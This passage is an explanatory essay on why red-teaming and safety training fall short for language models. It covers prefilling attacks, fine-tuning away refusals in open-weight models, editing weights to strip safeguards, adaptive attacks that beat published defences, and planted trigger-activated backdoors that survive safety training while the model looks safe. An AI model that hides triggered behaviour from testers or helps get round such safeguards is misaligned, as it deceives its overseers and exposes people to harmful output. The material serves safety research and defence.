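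This is a weakness because an attacker can sometimes write the opening words of the model's reply, which researchers call prefilling. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can do this, and some companies' interfaces have allowed it too. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of starting to write the con man's text message for the clerk, and a 90% chance of finishing it once it has started. The chance of a complete message is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. If training cuts the chance of starting to 0.1% but doesn't change the chance of finishing, the chance of a complete message falls to 0.09%, which would look excellent in an ordinary test. But an attacker who supplies the opening words still gets the rest of the message 90% of the time.

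The usual ways of training on red-team data don't correct the problem. People who write target answers don't naturally begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse, so supervised fine-tuning lacks examples of a model stopping partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces the dangerous continuation, so the reward model has little opportunity to penalise it.

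Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples. Each of their 256 training items had a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The model trained half the time on the refusal alone and half the time on the refusal placed after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behaviour. The training cut the success rate of prefilling on Llama 2's chat model from between 42% and 57%, depending on how much text the attacker supplied, to between 3% and 5%. The model's helpfulness hardly changed. Attacks that add a computed string of odd characters to the request still worked 18% of the time, down from 37%.

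A developer could build such examples from red-teamers' records. The first lines of the harmful response that the clerk got from the model would make a good training item if they were followed by a switch to a safe answer, though the whole response is useless as a target answer.

The repair works best on the attack it imitates. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, let a refusal run for a while and then inserted a short piece of harmful text into the middle of it. The model often carried on from the harmful text. They trained Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model in three ways and measured how often each attack succeeded, with harmful text of 25 to 100 tokens:

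| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inserted later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Refusals after a harmful start, as in Qi and colleagues | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Refusals after harmful text placed anywhere | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Lyu and colleagues also explain why safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Even a base model will usually continue a refusal once it has begun, so training has very little to correct in the later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had reached a similar diagnosis.

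The third kind of training also helped against four types of attack it hadn't used. For example, the success rate of the odd-character attack fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. But that comparison was with the original chat model, so part of the gain may come from the additional refusals rather than from where the harmful text was placed.

These are small, old models, but newer and larger ones have the same weakness. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 23 types of prefilling on 50 models from six providers, using 179 plainly harmful requests, many of them about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Every model gave some harmful answers. An attacker who could try all 23 types got harmful answers to nearly every request from most of the large recent models, and to 75% of requests from the most resistant one. Some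 models that reason before answering were better at resisting general-purpose prefills, but not prefills tailored to them.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead assumes that safety training will act early in the answer. It trains the model to begin with an explicit assessment of the request and a decision that governs the rest. This should be harder for an attacker to overcome than a stock refusal. It is less clear whether it would stop someone who can write the assessment for the model, given what Struppek and colleagues found with reasoning models.

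### Models that anyone can retrain

When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, other people can continue the training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After six small updates, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as summaries of conversations, also weakened its refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that removed the safety training from the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing.

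*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that closed models have the same weakness if the company lets customers fine-tune them. But the company controls the procedure and, as Qi and colleagues showed, can limit how far fine-tuning changes the first five tokens of an answer. With that limit, the same 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it, and the model could still learn ordinary tasks. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to apply the limit.

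Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two of these safeguards, TAR and SEAM, after training both on the comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. SEAM alters the model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general abilities.

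Without fine-tuning, Kuo and colleagues found the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edited the weights to remove it. On requests from BeaverTails, harmful answers rose from 5% to 26% in the model safeguarded with TAR and from 2% to 73% in the one safeguarded with SEAM. They counted a request as a success if any of 96 settings produced a harmful answer, which favours the attacker, but ten settings chosen in advance achieved about 85% of the full effect on average. The safeguards had made the models less likely to use their dangerous knowledge but had not removed it.

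A developer can instead keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering the pre-training text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that removing text related to biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning as methods applied after pre-training did. The best of those methods withstood only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of them.

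Filtering suits narrow technical subjects that most users never need. It would do little to prevent the clerk's fraud, because a model that can write a convincing message from a worried relative can also write a false one. Training on red-teamers' attacks can therefore make the released version of a model with public weights safer for ordinary users, but it offers little protection against anyone willing to alter the model.

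### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can learn from a defence without having the model's weights. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

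Three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested worked by training the model on attacks. One had let through 2% of a fixed set of prompt injections, but it let through 96% when a program kept revising its attacks in response to the results. Another, designed to stop jailbreaks, failed on every request in the test. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier research on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed against new ones. In that research, training produced real resistance only when it included a search for new attacks on the current version of the model, and only against the kinds of attack in the search.

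More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, they collectively beat every defence, while the automated search beat 69%. The researchers concluded that developers couldn't yet rely on automated attacks alone. Nine months later, OpenAI's result with GPT-Red suggested otherwise, but it covered only prompt injection and the conditions weren't equal.

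GPT-Red is also a partial answer to the paper's criticism, because OpenAI trains it alongside the models that defend against it, as in the training that worked for images. Another answer is that the paper's experiments used a lot of computing power to test whether a defence could fail, and deliberately ignored how hard it was to break. A fraudster who would need days of computing to get one text message will probably write it himself. Difficulty offers less protection against biological weapons, where one success could do enormous damage.

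Developers therefore add protections outside the model. A classifier can check requests or answers, and the company can update the classifier without retraining the assistant. Monitoring can connect messages that look harmless on their own. Account measures limit how often a person can try again, because attackers need to see many failures to adapt.

Suppose 1% of attacks get past the model and a classifier misses one in ten of those. The success rate per attempt is 0.1%. Someone who makes 200 independent attempts has an 18% chance of at least one success, compared with 87% if the model were the only protection. If the company closes the account after 15 attempts, the chance falls to 1.5%.

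In practice the protections fail together more often than this suggests, because an attacker can write a prompt to beat both the model and the classifier. Nasr and colleagues did so with all four detectors they tested, succeeding at least 71% of the time against each. Their attacks had access to each detector's confidence score, which a company can hide. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Wei and colleagues add that a filter less capable than the model may miss content that only the model can decode, such as an encoded message. An attacker can also open new accounts, and anyone running a downloaded model can leave out all of these protections.

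### Behaviour that red-teamers never see

A red-teamer can rate only the responses she sees. If the model behaves badly only under a condition she never creates, she will rate all its responses as good, and training on those ratings won't change the bad behaviour.

In a small experiment, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and another 100 paired with harmful answers. Each request in the second set also contained a trigger, a particular piece of text. The trained model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of harmful requests without the trigger and 90.9% of those with it, so it would have seemed fairly safe to a red-teamer who didn't know the trigger.

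Searching for triggers and training on the ones found may not remove the planted behaviour they set off. Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training could remove such behaviour in "Sleeper Agents" (2024). According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and training on adversarial prompts. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe while keeping the behaviour.

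Training on collected attacks can fail to remove a bad behaviour because a model can fit the same data in two ways. Suppose a model misbehaves when it sees a certain phrase, and red-teamers find that similar phrases also trigger the misbehaviour. If the developer trains the model to behave well on those prompts, the model may stop misbehaving altogether, or it may still misbehave on the exact phrase. It will score equally well on the red-teamers' prompts in either case.

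The main objection is that the researchers had planted the behaviour. Their result shows that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training creates it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) partly answers this objection. It examines three common remedies for models that have picked up broad misbehaviour from narrow, bad training data. After each remedy, the models behaved well in standard tests but could still misbehave in contexts that resembled the original training data, even though nobody had designed those contexts as triggers. In this study too, researchers chose the bad data, so it doesn't show how often a commercial model ends up this way.

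Examining a model's internals may help when prompts fail to reveal a hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model with a planted trigger about deployment, and the method ranked a group of deployment-related phrases as most suspicious. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role play as an archaic character. None of the suggested prompts set off the hidden behaviour in either model. Red-teamers who used them as ordinary tests would have reported no problem, but they could have used them as clues about where to search.

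### A proof about rare behaviour

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) argues mathematically that safety training can't be enough. It shows that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a behaviour rare but not impossible, some prompt will bring it out.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, *P*<sub>−</sub>, and a well-behaved part, *P*<sub>+</sub>:

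*P* = *α* *P*<sub>−</sub> + (1 − *α*) *P*<sub>+</sub>

Here *α* is the weight of the bad part before the model has seen a prompt, and safety training makes it very small. But the weights shift as the model reads. A sentence that the bad part would be much more likely to write counts as evidence for the bad part, in the way that a few lines of verse make a reader expect more verse. If each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by about exp(*β*), a prompt needs at most this many sentences:

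(1/*β*) × (ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4)

The number *ε* sets how close the model's behaviour must come to that of the bad part.

Based on experiments with Llama models, the researchers suggest values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/*α*) and 5 to 20 for *β*. With values of 18 and 5, the bad part starts with a weight of about one in 66 million, and each sentence multiplies its odds by about 148. Its weight is about 5% after three sentences, 88% after four, and 99.9% after five. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only ln(1,000)/5, or about 1.4 sentences, to the number needed, so even very successful training adds little protection.

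Wolf and colleagues tested the prediction on a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. They could not extract its bad part, so they fine-tuned a copy to express a disagreeable personality and prompted the chat model with sentences from that copy. The chat model began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, as the theory predicted. A standing instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

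The theorem's relevance to real attacks depends on its assumptions. One is that the behaviour is not impossible, which is true of nearly every behaviour because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. The stronger assumption is that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt contains, and stays clearly different from the good part however long the prompt becomes. Training a model to recover after harmful text, as Qi and colleagues did, is an attempt to make this stronger assumption false, but the theorem doesn't establish whether such training can succeed.

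The proof also covers only the model's next sentence. A disagreeable remark fits in one sentence, but a usable plan for a weapon needs many correct steps, and no prompt can draw out knowledge that the model doesn't have. The proof leaves out classifiers, monitors and account limits as well. The researchers suggest that a cap on prompt length could help in theory, but they estimate that it would have to be a few sentences, which would make the assistant nearly useless. The theorem is a good reason to distrust any claim that fine-tuning has made a behaviour unreachable, but it doesn't show how long a real attacker would need to find the prompt.

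### Who decides what counts as a failure

Some limits come from the developer's decisions rather than from how models learn. The developer chooses which harms red-teamers look for, writes the content rules, settles disputed answers and decides what to publish. If a subject is missing from the campaign, even skilled red-teamers will not add it to the training data.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined cases from industry and a large body of research. They accept that red-teaming is valuable and that companies may use it well out of public view. But they argue that presenting it as a solution to every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective without protecting much. They propose a list of questions to guide future exercises.

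Red-teaming could become a substitute for accountability. A statement that a hundred outsiders tested a model sounds like an independent inspection, but inspectors normally apply standards set outside the company and report to someone outside it. OpenAI's assessors need its written approval to publish their work, and OpenAI judged which of the jailbreaks reported for GPT-5 were serious. When a system card describes "remediation" without details, readers can't check whether the company fixed a reported problem or even counted it as one.

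*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises AI red-teaming's narrow focus on technical flaws in models. In its older military and security sense, red-teaming asks whether a proposed solution suits the problem. A red-teamer with a chat window can find out whether a bank's assistant will write a scam message, but she can't use it to ask whether the bank should let an assistant advise elderly customers on payments. Rating the assistant's responses wouldn't record her answer to that question either.

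Developers have responded to criticism of red-teaming. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current red-teaming works. It presents case studies and describes how the company's teams imitate real attacks on complete products, rather than testing only the model. This partly addresses the complaint that red-teaming is too narrow, but it is still a company's account of its own work. OpenAI has conceded that red-teaming alone can't measure risk, and it has fixed flaws that British and American government testers found.

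Because government testers don't depend on the company for their income, they are a better answer to the critics than more paid red-teamers would be. Developers could also announce, before a campaign begins, which harms it will cover, which it will leave out, and what result would delay the release. This wouldn't require publishing any jailbreaks, and it would let outsiders judge the scope and compare the company's decision with what it had promised.

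Training on the results can't provide this kind of check, because it moves the model closer to the company's rules, whatever they are. If the clerk thinks the rule on crime fiction is too lax, she can say so in her notes, but the company that wrote the rule decides whether she is right.
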